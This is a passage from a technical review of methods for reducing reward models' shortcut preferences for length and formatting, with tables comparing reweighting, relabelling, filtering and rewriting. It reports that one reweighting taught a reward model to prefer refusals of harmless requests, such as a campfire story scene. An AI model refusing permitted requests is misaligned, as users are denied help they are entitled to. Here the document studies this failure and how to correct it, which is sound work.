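The first column should be zero throughout, but Wang and colleagues had to estimate the average training loss from small batches. Subtracting this estimate seems to have had almost no effect, judging by the truncated pairs they later removed. Both responses in those pairs are identical, so the pairs' loss never varies and their susceptibility is just the subtracted term. That term was 0.002 or less in size on all three splits, too small to bring the first column to zero. The published values are therefore close to the effect of adding weight to a subset without taking any from the rest. Subtracting the first column gives the effect of moving weight to the subset from the average pair.

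In every domain, OffsetBias pairs lower the Hard loss more than the average pair does, and in every domain except code they raise the Easy loss. The pairs contain general instructions, but their estimated benefit extends to maths and to refusals of harmful requests. More weight on OffsetBias is also estimated to raise the loss on harmless prompts that the model should answer, even in the Normal split, where both responses have the same style. A full answer is usually longer than a refusal, so a model that learns from OffsetBias to prefer shorter responses will tend to prefer the refusal.

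For Magpie Ultra, 13 of the 15 published values are negative, so giving it more weight would lower the loss nearly everywhere. The other two values, +3.5 and +1.4, are small, and the table has no error bars. All the pairs share the same 400 sampled models, so averaging over 22,624 pairs doesn't remove the error from sampling those models. The two positive values are therefore weak evidence that Magpie Ultra does any harm in absolute terms.

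Compared with the average pair, though, Magpie Ultra does better on Easy and worse on Hard in all five domains. One would expect this if it taught a mild preference for length or formatting that carried over from its mostly maths and code prompts. In a mixture of fixed size, less helpful data takes the place of more helpful data. On Hard chat, Magpie Ultra is 22.1 worse than average and makes up 30% of the data, while OffsetBias is 47.0 better and makes up 11%, so their effects roughly cancel.

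Wang and colleagues were surprised that their method lowered the weight of Magpie Ultra, because its pairs looked reasonable when they read them. One example asks for the probability of getting fewer heads than tails in ten coin flips. The chosen response works through the cases in order but omits the case of no heads, while the rejected one is garbled and continues into invented conversation turns. Wang and colleagues say that an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model, which has learned only to continue text, wrote the rejected ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues instead say that both responses come from the same set of generated answers. Wang and colleagues' account would explain the invented turns, and the differences between the two models' writing would give a reward model another cue.

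These averages remain estimates for one trained model, because Wang and colleagues did not retrain without either subset.

### Retraining with the new weights

Retraining with the main target's weights raised overall Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds, and lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The table gives the changes by domain.

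| Domain | Easy before | Easy change | Normal change | Hard before | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | −25.0 | +1.1 | 29.9% | +36.0 |
| Code | 73.0% | +0.2 | +0.7 | 29.1% | +0.3 |
| Maths | 88.7% | −11.4 | −2.2 | 21.4% | +13.7 |
| Should refuse | 99.1% | −6.3 | +0.7 | 96.9% | +2.9 |
| Should answer | 96.3% | −44.1 | −16.8 | 74.9% | +14.2 |
| Overall | 87.6% | −14.0 | −1.5 | 42.4% | +14.2 |

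The gain on Hard and the loss on Easy almost canceled out, and Normal accuracy did not improve. The retrained model relies less on style but is no better at telling correct from incorrect responses of the same style. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy disappeared, with both at about 66%.

The target was not specific to chat, the smallest of RM-Bench's domains, yet chat had by far the largest gain on Hard. This suggests that chat and the larger domains share part of the preference for style. On code, neither Easy nor Hard accuracy changed, and Easy is still 44 points higher. The model may judge the length of code separately, as in the worked example with a maths-only feature. Or it may hardly be able to tell correct code from incorrect code (its Normal accuracy is only 52%), in which case even a much weaker preference for length would still decide most pairs.

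RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test, so the gain on Hard partly measures how well the method met its target. The weights depend on the benchmark only through three average losses, so they have little room to memorise individual items, but they could still fit the way RM-Bench varies style. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check because its prompts were not used to compute the susceptibilities. However, Wang and colleagues looked at its scores when they chose the target and strength, so the 1.4-point loss may be an underestimate.

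### Tracing the damage to 2,112 pairs

The largest side effect was on harmless prompts that look alarming. On the Easy comparisons for these prompts, where the correct answer has the richer style, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% after retraining. Accuracy was 89.1% when the correct answer had the plainer style, so the model's earlier preference for the richer style had reversed.

Wang and colleagues suspected a problem with training pairs in which the chosen response is a full answer and the rejected one is a short refusal. They searched for refusal phrases and found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. The average was 0.27 for the 2,112 of them in which the chosen response had more than twice as many words as the rejected one. More than a quarter of those 2,112 pairs had negative weights,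 so retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal in those cases.

Length accounts for about 60% of this reduction, and the rest is specific to refusals. Pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long as the rejected one, but the rejected one was not a refusal, had an average weight of 0.56.

| Source | Average weight | Pairs with a short rejected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 1.07 | 2 |
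| Magpie Ultra | 0.92 | 77 |
| OffsetBias | 1.05 | 1 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.64 | 1,956 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.89 | 76 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 1.10 | 0 |
| Magpie Air | 1.05 | 0 |

Nearly all of these pairs come from WildGuardMix, and all but one of the WildGuardMix pairs have a harmless prompt. In one, the user asks for a story scene in which two characters must put out a campfire without attracting attention. The chosen response writes the scene, and the rejected one refuses to describe how to smother a fire. These are the cue-opposed pairs for refusal wording, and the new weights had largely removed or reversed them.

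To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the other weights alone and retrained over five seeds. The loss of Easy accuracy on harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the loss on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard rose slightly to 14.6 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was unchanged. Reweighting fewer than 3% of the training pairs therefore accounted for about 70% of the loss on Easy, and restoring their weights did not weaken the correction for length elsewhere.

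This is stronger evidence than most of the dataset comparisons because the two training sets contain the same pairs, the change affects a small, clearly defined class, and the results cover each split separately. However, it mainly shows an effect within safety, since reweighting safety pairs changed accuracy on safety prompts. The remaining 13.3-point loss could include an effect from other domains, where pairs with a longer chosen response still had reduced weights. It could also come from the 1,354 other pairs with a rejected refusal, whose weights did not return to 1.

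The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of reducing a weight from the effect of swapping the labels. Setting negative weights to zero instead of swapping the labels would show how much of the damage came from the swaps.

### A finer target, a milder one and length alone

The main target pools all domains, so it can make the model much worse on harmless prompts in exchange for gains elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also tried a target with 15 parts, one for each split in each of the five domains. It raises each domain's Easy loss, lowers its Hard loss by the same amount and holds its Normal loss steady. A third version uses the three-part target (4, −1, −2) at a lower strength. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points.

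| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Main target, refusal pairs restored | −10.9 | +0.1 | +14.6 | −1.4 |
| Milder target | −6.8 | −0.8 | +9.2 | −0.2 |
| Fifteen-part target | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Length only (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

The fifteen-part target solved the problem on harmless prompts without treating the refusal pairs specially. Easy accuracy on those prompts fell by only 1.7 points, and Hard accuracy rose by 9.8. Hard accuracy also rose by 12.1 points in chat and 22.7 in maths, but the 2.1-point gain in code was within the margin of error.

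The target with more parts lowered the RewardBench 2 score three times as much as the main target did. Having more parts can let a target fit RM-Bench more closely, and this one also gave 18.1% of the pairs negative weights, compared with 5.3% for the main target. Retraining therefore swapped the labels of about 13,500 pairs, many of which had presumably been labeled correctly. The milder target raised Hard accuracy almost as much with no clear drop on RewardBench 2, although in a single run it still lowered Easy accuracy on harmless prompts by 24.9 points.

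The main target's weights fall as the chosen response gets longer relative to the rejected one, but the correlation is only −0.23, so length explains about 5% of their variation. Reweighting for this target therefore differs from lowering the weight of every pair whose chosen response is longer, which might be a simpler method since RM-Bench varies length. Headings and lists correlate more weakly with the weights, and hardly at all among pairs of similar length. For the fifteen-part target, even the correlation with length is close to zero.

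Wang and colleagues also tested weights based on length alone, which overcorrected. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% and Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the model favoured plainer responses. The comparison puts length weighting at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the weights fell from about 3.4 to −1.5 over the range they changed, a much stronger intervention than the main target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler slope might work better. Without a test of one that achieves the same gain on Hard as the susceptibility weights, it is unclear how much the compute-intensive susceptibilities add to a simple correction for length.

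### The same weights on other models

Wang and colleagues reused the pair weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without computing new susceptibilities. The results are again averages over five seeds.

| Model | Easy, main target | Hard, main target | RewardBench 2, main target | Hard, fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 |
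| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights worked about as well on a model three times larger as on the one used to compute them. Developers could therefore compute the weights on a small model and use them on a larger one, at least within the same family.

The weak result for Llama is harder to explain. Its Hard accuracy on the unmodified data was 46.6%, so it had plenty of room to improve. If the new weights had only made length a worse predictor of the labels, any model trained with them should have relied less on length. The weights must instead depend partly on how Gemma represents these pairs. Differences in training may also contribute, but Llama's learning rate was only slightly higher than that of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which responded strongly. The averages for OffsetBias and Magpie Ultra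 might also be different if someone computed them on Llama.

### Switching off formatting features instead

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward model's style bias without retraining it. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and plain-text copies with the same words. Sun and colleagues looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown versions, and set the ten strongest to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

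Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by 3.4 to 10.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 points on average. Average safety accuracy changed by less than a point. When Sun and colleagues chose the features using pairs from RM-Bench itself, the gain on Hard for one Skywork model rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points. This result is the fairer one to compare with patterning, which also takes its target from RM-Bench. The two methods then gain about the same on Hard, but SteerRM lost 6.9 points on Easy, half as much as patterning. However, the two methods were tested on different reward models, and SteerRM has no published results on RewardBench 2.

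The two methods also seem to address different cues. SteerRM targets Markdown, while patterning's weights vary with length and show little relation to formatting once length is equal. RM-Bench's Hard split contains both cues, so combining the methods might help more than using either alone.

SteerRM can also overcorrect. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in the Skywork model and switched them off in a reward model from the Tülu 3 project. Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The drop in Normal accuracy suggests that this model also used the features to judge content.

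Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers of each network, and Sun and colleagues found them using a mix of chat, reasoning, maths and code examples. This fits the assumption that a reward model represents a cue such as bold text in a similar way in every domain. However, later layers could combine the cue with the subject of the prompt. Measuring Hard accuracy in each domain with the features on and off would help show whether they do.

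## Filtering, balancing and rewriting preference pairs

Wang and colleagues kept every pair in the Skywork data and changed only how much each one counted. Developers more often delete some pairs, reverse the labels of others, or write new ones in which a cue no longer predicts the label. Some of these methods work only if someone identifies the cue beforehand, and few of the tests report accuracy on safety or code separately.

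### Relabelling 40 million pairs

The largest public effort is Skywork-Reward-V2, for which Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and filtered them down to 26 million in two stages.

The first stage produced about a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from version 0.2 of the Skywork data. For each pair, a language model wrote a guideline describing what a good answer to the prompt needs. People checked some of the pairs against these guidelines, using search engines to check facts and a language model to run any code. In each round, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They took up to eight similar pairs from the pool for each checked pair the model got wrong, and fewer for each pair it got right. A group of language models then voted on the new pairs' labels, with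 similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage processed the remaining millions of pairs without human review. A pair passed the main test if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models.

The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the first-stage pairs, from an early version of the project.

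| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Bad pairs removed | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Bad pairs removed, some put back with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| Removed without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Removed and reversed without human guidance | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |

Adding another 12 million raw pairs in the second stage left the model no better than the one trained on the starting data. Reversing labels added four points after round 8. Shen and colleagues had found that reward models tolerate random label errors fairly well, so errors that do this much harm may be systematic. But reversal also returns pairs to the training set, which could explain some of the gain.

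Human labels did not help much by themselves. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when people had the guidelines and other notes on each pair, and to 74.2 when they had search engines and other tools.

This method doesn't require anyone to name a cue. The new model built on Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than the group's 2024 model, which has the same base, in all six domains of RewardBench 2. The gains ranged from 2.2 points (focus) to 23.7 (precise instruction following), with a gain of 3.4 in safety. On RM-Bench, Hard accuracy rose from 46.6% to 86.5% and Easy accuracy from 89.0% to 97.0%, whereas susceptibility weights and SteerRM had both raised Hard accuracy but lowered Easy accuracy.

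These comparisons are between finished models whose training sets differ more than 300-fold in size, and the ablations report only averages, so we can't tell from them which pairs removed the shortcut. The base model matters too, since a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on the same 26 million pairs still scored 90.3% on Easy but 54.8% on Hard.

### When the filter has the shortcut

A reward model used to filter preference pairs can remove the ones that would have corrected its mistakes. Suppose every label in a dataset is correct, the longer response is chosen in 60% of pairs, and the filter keeps only the pairs where it agrees with the label. Suppose also that the filter is as accurate as the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on the unmodified Skywork data, which scores 87.6% when the better response has the richer style and 42.4% when it has the plainer one. If we treat the longer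 response as the one with the richer style, the filter keeps 69.6% of the original dataset, made up of 52.6% where the longer response was chosen and 17.0% where the shorter one was. The longer response is now chosen in 76% of the remaining pairs, and the best fixed bonus for length rises from 0.41 to 1.13, even though every label is still correct.

Liu and colleagues checked their filters by asking people about samples of the pairs that each filter would keep or reverse.

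| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| 2024 Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both 2024 models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-checked pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Last two together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models brought no improvement, as expected if they share most of their errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that their own pair of filters reduces spurious correlations. Agreement of 86% is better than 71%, but the remaining 14% could still lean towards longer or better formatted responses. Splitting the sample by which response is longer would settle this with little work.

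### UltraMix

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) relied more heavily on a reward model. They combined five public datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama labelled each prompt's task, difficulty and quality, and a reward model called FsfairX scored both responses. FsfairX agreed with the existing preference label in only 70% to 80% of pairs in the four general datasets.

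Djuhera and colleagues' first recipe dropped pairs with very easy prompts. It kept the rest if the prompt was good or excellent, the chosen response outscored the rejected one, and the chosen response's score cleared a threshold. The threshold was the 25th percentile for the general datasets and the 80th for the code dataset. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. Language models trained on them did slightly better on average than models trained on TuluDPO, the best single dataset, but worse on code and instruction following. Filtering had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 49% in TuluDPO to 29%, and of reasoning prompts from 19% to 6%. The researchers therefore added 17,000 maths and code pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, with a looser standard of prompt quality for the 3,000. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.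 All eight language models they tried did better on average when trained on UltraMix than on TuluDPO.

The ablations show what each filter does to different tasks. These scores are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Benchmark | TuluDPO | Reward filter only | Prompt-quality filter only | All steps except the reward filter | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.8 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 63.3 |
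| Instruction following (IFEval) | 80.4 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.5 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 22.7 | 13.8 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 67.2 | 59.1 | 64.1 | 61.0 | 69.1 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 54.0 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 56.0 |

With the reward filter alone, the mixture did worse than TuluDPO, especially in maths and code. Yet applying the same filter within any one of the five datasets raised the average score by 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the lower scores may come from the filter changing the balance of the mixture. A larger share of code pairs could explain the fall in maths, since training on Code-Preference-Pairs alone gave 15.1 on MATH, but not the fall in code, where that dataset alone gave 70.7. Training on the five datasets pooled without any filter would help test this explanation.

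FsfairX also has known biases. Its developers trained it on the 700,000-pair RLHFlow mixture, and a reward model trained on that mixture strongly favoured bold text in the survey by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues. In Code-Preference-Pairs, Djuhera and colleagues noticed pairs in which both programs do the same thing and the chosen one merely has more commentary. A filter that gives higher scores to commentary would keep those pairs. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model and got broadly similar results, but this is reassuring only if the second model has different biases.

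UltraMix doesn't require anyone to name the cue, but the evidence for it is indirect. Djuhera and colleagues trained language models with DPO and didn't train any reward models, and none of their 14 benchmarks tests refusals. They also adjusted the recipe after seeing where the first version fell short on the same benchmarks, so the final scores are probably somewhat inflated.

### Large and small quality gaps

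Skywork-Reward-V2 looks for pairs like those its reward model gets wrong, while UltraMix removes pairs whose labels disagree with its reward model's preferences. The wider literature is also divided over difficult pairs. Moya and colleagues note in *Selective Tie Learning* that some methods seek out uncertain comparisons and others filter out difficult ones.

Some of the disagreement arises because "difficult" can mean a hard prompt, a small difference in quality, or a small or negative margin under the current model. But even if everyone used it to mean a small difference in quality, such pairs could help or harm, as the invented maths and chat example shows. Its original solution has a quality weight $a$ of 2 and a length weight $b$ of 1, so the model misranks cue-opposed pairs with a quality gap below 0.5. The table shows the smallest weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1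 when one more kind of pair is added to the training data.

| Pairs added | $a$ | $b$ | Misjudges cue-opposed pairs with a gap below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gap of 2, shorter response chosen | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gap of 0.5, longer response chosen | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gap of 0.5, shorter response chosen | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gap of 0.5, longer and worse response chosen by mistake | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

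Pairs with a large gap have no effect on the model, because it already ranks them by a wide margin. Correctly labelled pairs with a small gap are the most useful if they oppose the cue, but they don't help if they agree with it. Mislabelled small-gap pairs do the most harm, and labellers are most likely to make mistakes when the gap is small. A labeller who overrates length will make those mistakes in favour of the longer response.

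Whether difficult pairs help should therefore depend on who labelled them. That would fit both projects, since Liu and colleagues paid for new labels on difficult pairs, while Djuhera and colleagues didn't and got better results without those pairs. It would also fit the safety reward model of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, which got worse with pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Those pairs may have had noisy labels.

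### Choosing ties

Pairs with no quality gap at all allow a controlled test, because an experimenter can assign their labels at random and so rule out mistakes that favour the cue. In the hotel-choice task described earlier, such ties weakened a cue, and some did so much more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* also explains the difference. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie with margin $m$ and its slope are

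$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\right], \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

For a tied pair, the slope of the loss is zero at a margin of 0, 0.23 at a margin of 1 and 0.45 at a margin of 3. Since the two responses are equally good, any margin must come from the cue, so ties with larger margins train the model more strongly against using it.

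A tie that pushes strongly on the model can still increase its reliance on the cue, because changing one weight makes training readjust the others. Moya and colleagues therefore also derive an influence score that accounts for the curvature of the loss. In a linear model, the score predicted the direction of a single tie's effect 99.8% of the time, including when the tie increased reliance. However, ranking ties by margin worked about as well and requires only a forward pass, while computing the influence score requires gradients and an approximate Hessian. On the hotel data, 300 ties with large margins worked better than 750 random ones.

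In a test on safety data, the researchers added emojis to both responses in pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, usually more to the safe one, and reversed that pattern in the test data. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy without emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy was 68.4% when they chose the ties with the largest margins and 59.3% when they chose ties at random, so much of the shortcut remained. Both tasks used language models trained with DPO and cues the researchers had planted. They did not measure accuracy in chat or code.

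Adding ties also weakens a cue without fully removing it. Suppose a subset has pairs of equal quality in which the longer response always wins. If we add the same number of ties and count each as half a win, the longer response still wins 75% of the time, so the best bonus for length is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

Finally, rewriting requires knowing the cue and how to change it without changing quality. Deleting emojis is easy, but shortening an answer by half usually removes something of value. Similarly, a refusal can be just as good without its apology, but turning it into an answer changes its quality.

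### Rewriting the rejected response

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to change five features of answers: length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured how much existing reward models favour each. GPT-4o answered 100 questions per feature, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking general effects of rewriting for an effect of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

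The four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. The models scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, compared with 21% for people. They favored lists 89.5% of the time, and people did so at roughly the same rate. Across the five features, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon.

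To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated at +0.36 on average with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training amplifies small imbalances in human preferences.

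The evidence for amplification is mixed. The figure for lists rose from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the models, but the figure for jargon fell from 54.4% to 47.5%. As in the earlier tests with bold text, a higher percentage does not necessarily mean a stronger preference. The reward model ArmoRM supplied most of the training labels, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as mainly human, so some of the gap between models and people may reflect ArmoRM's preferences.

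Their remedy takes training pairs in which neither response has the feature and uses GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They trained the existing reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they added 250 pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data closer to ordinary conversation. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

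| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only vagueness and jargon improved clearly. The models had not overrated sycophancy or structure to begin with, and the new pairs seem to have made them underrate both. The design carries this risk because the rewritten feature appears only in the rejected responses, so a model can learn to penalise it everywhere. The method therefore requires someone to name the cue and check against human judgments that the model overrates it.

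Training on the length, jargon and vagueness pairs together reduced the preference for longer responses from 60% to 45% and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. Training on pairs for a single feature left the RewardBench average almost unchanged. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no separate results for safety, maths or code, so the average could hide opposite changes in these categories. For example, a penalty on lists might help a model reject numbered instructions for something harmful but make it less accurate at judging maths solutions set out in steps.

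### Edits that respect the domain

A rewrite that is harmless in chat can ruin a proof or a program, so *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses different editing rules for different subjects. For chat and safety, the rules strip headings and bullet points, cut repetition and padding, and replace confident or flattering phrases. For maths, they remove greetings and introductions but leave equations and reasoning alone. For code, they trim the explanation around the program and obvious comments inside it. An edited maths or code answer must keep every number. It must also share at least 85% of its tokens with the original for maths and 75% for code, compared with 55% for chat.

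DynaCF uses the edited responses to set weights and does not train on them. During training, it replaces the chosen response with each edited version and measures the change in margin. The score for a pair and its weight in the Bradley–Terry loss are

$$s = \text{mean}\,|m - m_{\text{edited}}| + \mu\,(\text{share of edits that reverse the ranking}), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Here $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversal. If an edit that should not matter changes the margin a lot, the pair gets less weight. Pairs with no valid edit keep full weight. The table compares ordinary training with DynaCF on HelpSteer3, using two sizes of Qwen3.

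| RM-Bench accuracy | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 65.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| Maths | 67.3% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Code | 62.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| Safety | 80.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Normal | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

No domain got worse. Hard accuracy rose, while Easy accuracy hardly changed. The RewardBench 2 score improved by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. The scores have no error bars, so the small gains in code could be due to chance.

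An ablation with the smaller model bears directly on whether shortcuts spread between domains.

| Editing rules | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules for everything | 70.4% | 67.9% | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| With maths rules | 70.7% | 69.1% | 62.9% | 86.5% |
| With code rules | 70.8% | 68.0% | 63.5% | 85.7% |
| With both | 71.2% | 69.2% | 63.4% | 88.7% |

Safety pairs get the general rules in every row of the ablation, yet safety accuracy rose by 3.8 points when the rules for maths and code pairs changed. So reweighting pairs in two domains seems to have changed accuracy in a third. This may have happened without removing a shortcut. General rules can damage maths and code answers, which would wrongly lower the weight of good pairs, and the special rules may just have restored those weights. The ablation would be more informative if it were repeated over several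 seeds, with safety accuracy split into Easy and Hard.

Adding the edited pairs to the training loss lowered the RM-Bench average from 73.1% to as low as 71.8%. Computing the weights only once, before training, gave 66.4%, which is below the 69.0% from ordinary training. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the untrained model has not yet formed the preferences the method is meant to detect.

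The formula gives a pair the minimum weight when the margin changes by a mean of at least 0.9, but margins have no fixed scale and tend to grow during training. It could therefore penalize the same relative sensitivity more heavily late in training than early on. DynaCF also edits only the chosen response, so it would not detect a cue in the rejected one, such as the stray marker in Magpie Ultra. Its rules cover only the cues that their designers thought of.

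### Changing the loss instead

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, leave the pairs alone and add two terms to the loss. Their method is called PRISM, like the unrelated dataset of conversations. It needs a measurement $\Phi_j$ of each cue in every response. Simple code measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The objective is

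$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\sigma(m_i - \lambda_1 K_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2, \qquad K_i = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_c)-\Phi_j(y_r)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The similarity $K_i$ is close to 1 when the two responses match on the cues and close to 0 when they differ a lot. The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. Subtracting $K_i$ pushes the model towards a slightly larger margin on matched pairs, where the cues can't separate the two responses. With $\lambda_1$ at most 0.1, this makes a matched pair's gradient only about 5% to 10% larger. The other term penalises any correlation between scores and cues across a batch.

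That second term has two drawbacks for a mixed dataset. First, it does not distinguish justified correlations from unjustified ones. It treats helpfulness as a cue, for example, which is odd when many of the labels are meant to record helpfulness. Second, it pools the whole batch, so a model that favours long answers in chat and short refusals in safety could have an overall correlation between reward and length near zero and still use length in both.

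Ye and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the RLHFlow mixture. Their method had higher RewardBench accuracy than ordinary training in Safety (91.1% versus 87.8%), Reasoning (93.1% versus 86.4%) and Chat Hard (68.3% versus 65.1%), but lower accuracy in Chat (98.7% versus 99.4%). The scores for ordinary training are identical to those listed for the RLHFlow project's own model, so other differences in training may explain some of the gain.

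Ye and colleagues report that their model's scores on RM-Bench have almost no correlation with an answer's length, tone or sycophancy. But its accuracy was 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard, so it still prefers the richer style when choosing between two answers to the same question. The gap is about the same as for the 2024 Skywork model of the same size.

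## Learning weights for examples and domains

Rewriting responses and penalising correlations both require someone to identify the cue in advance. Researchers can instead keep every pair and learn how much each part of the data should count. They learn either a weight for each pair, based on how training on it affects the model's performance on a trusted set of examples, or a weight for each domain, based on how far the model lags in that domain.

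### Differentiating the target loss through training

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Hedi Driss, Evan Frick and colleagues give each preference pair its own weight. They start with a small target set of reliable pairs from the domain they care about. Training multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss on pair $i$ by its weight $w_i$, and the target loss $L'$ is the resulting model's average loss on the target set. All weights start at 1, and the basic update is

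$$w \leftarrow \left[\,w-\eta\,\nabla_w L'\big(\mathcal{A}(w,\theta_0,T)\big)\right]_+$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(w,\theta_0,T)$ is the reward model after $T$ training steps from the initial parameters $\theta_0$, $\eta$ is the step size, and the brackets set negative weights to zero. The gradient, called a metagradient, has one entry per pair. Like an influence score, each entry measures the pair's effect on the target loss.

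A metagradient follows the actual training steps, whereas influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum. Driss and colleagues recompute the metagradient after every update, while Wang and colleagues computed their susceptibilities once. The metagradient method never reverses a label, because no weight can fall below zero.

In the invented maths and chat example, suppose the target set consists of chat pairs with a quality gap of 0.4, and the better response is longer in half of them. One update with a step size of 1 lowers the weight of each maths pair to 0.83, raises the weight of each chat pair with a shorter chosen response to 1.51, and hardly changes the other chat pairs. Retraining with these example weights lowers the model's weight on length from 0.82 to 0.61, although nobody identified length as a cue.

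Differentiating through a whole training run takes a lot of computing resources, so the researchers usually split each run into 10 or 20 segments and update the weights after each one. Differentiating through a single training step at a time, as some earlier methods do, worked much worse in their experiments.

A second version predicts each weight from the text of the pair:

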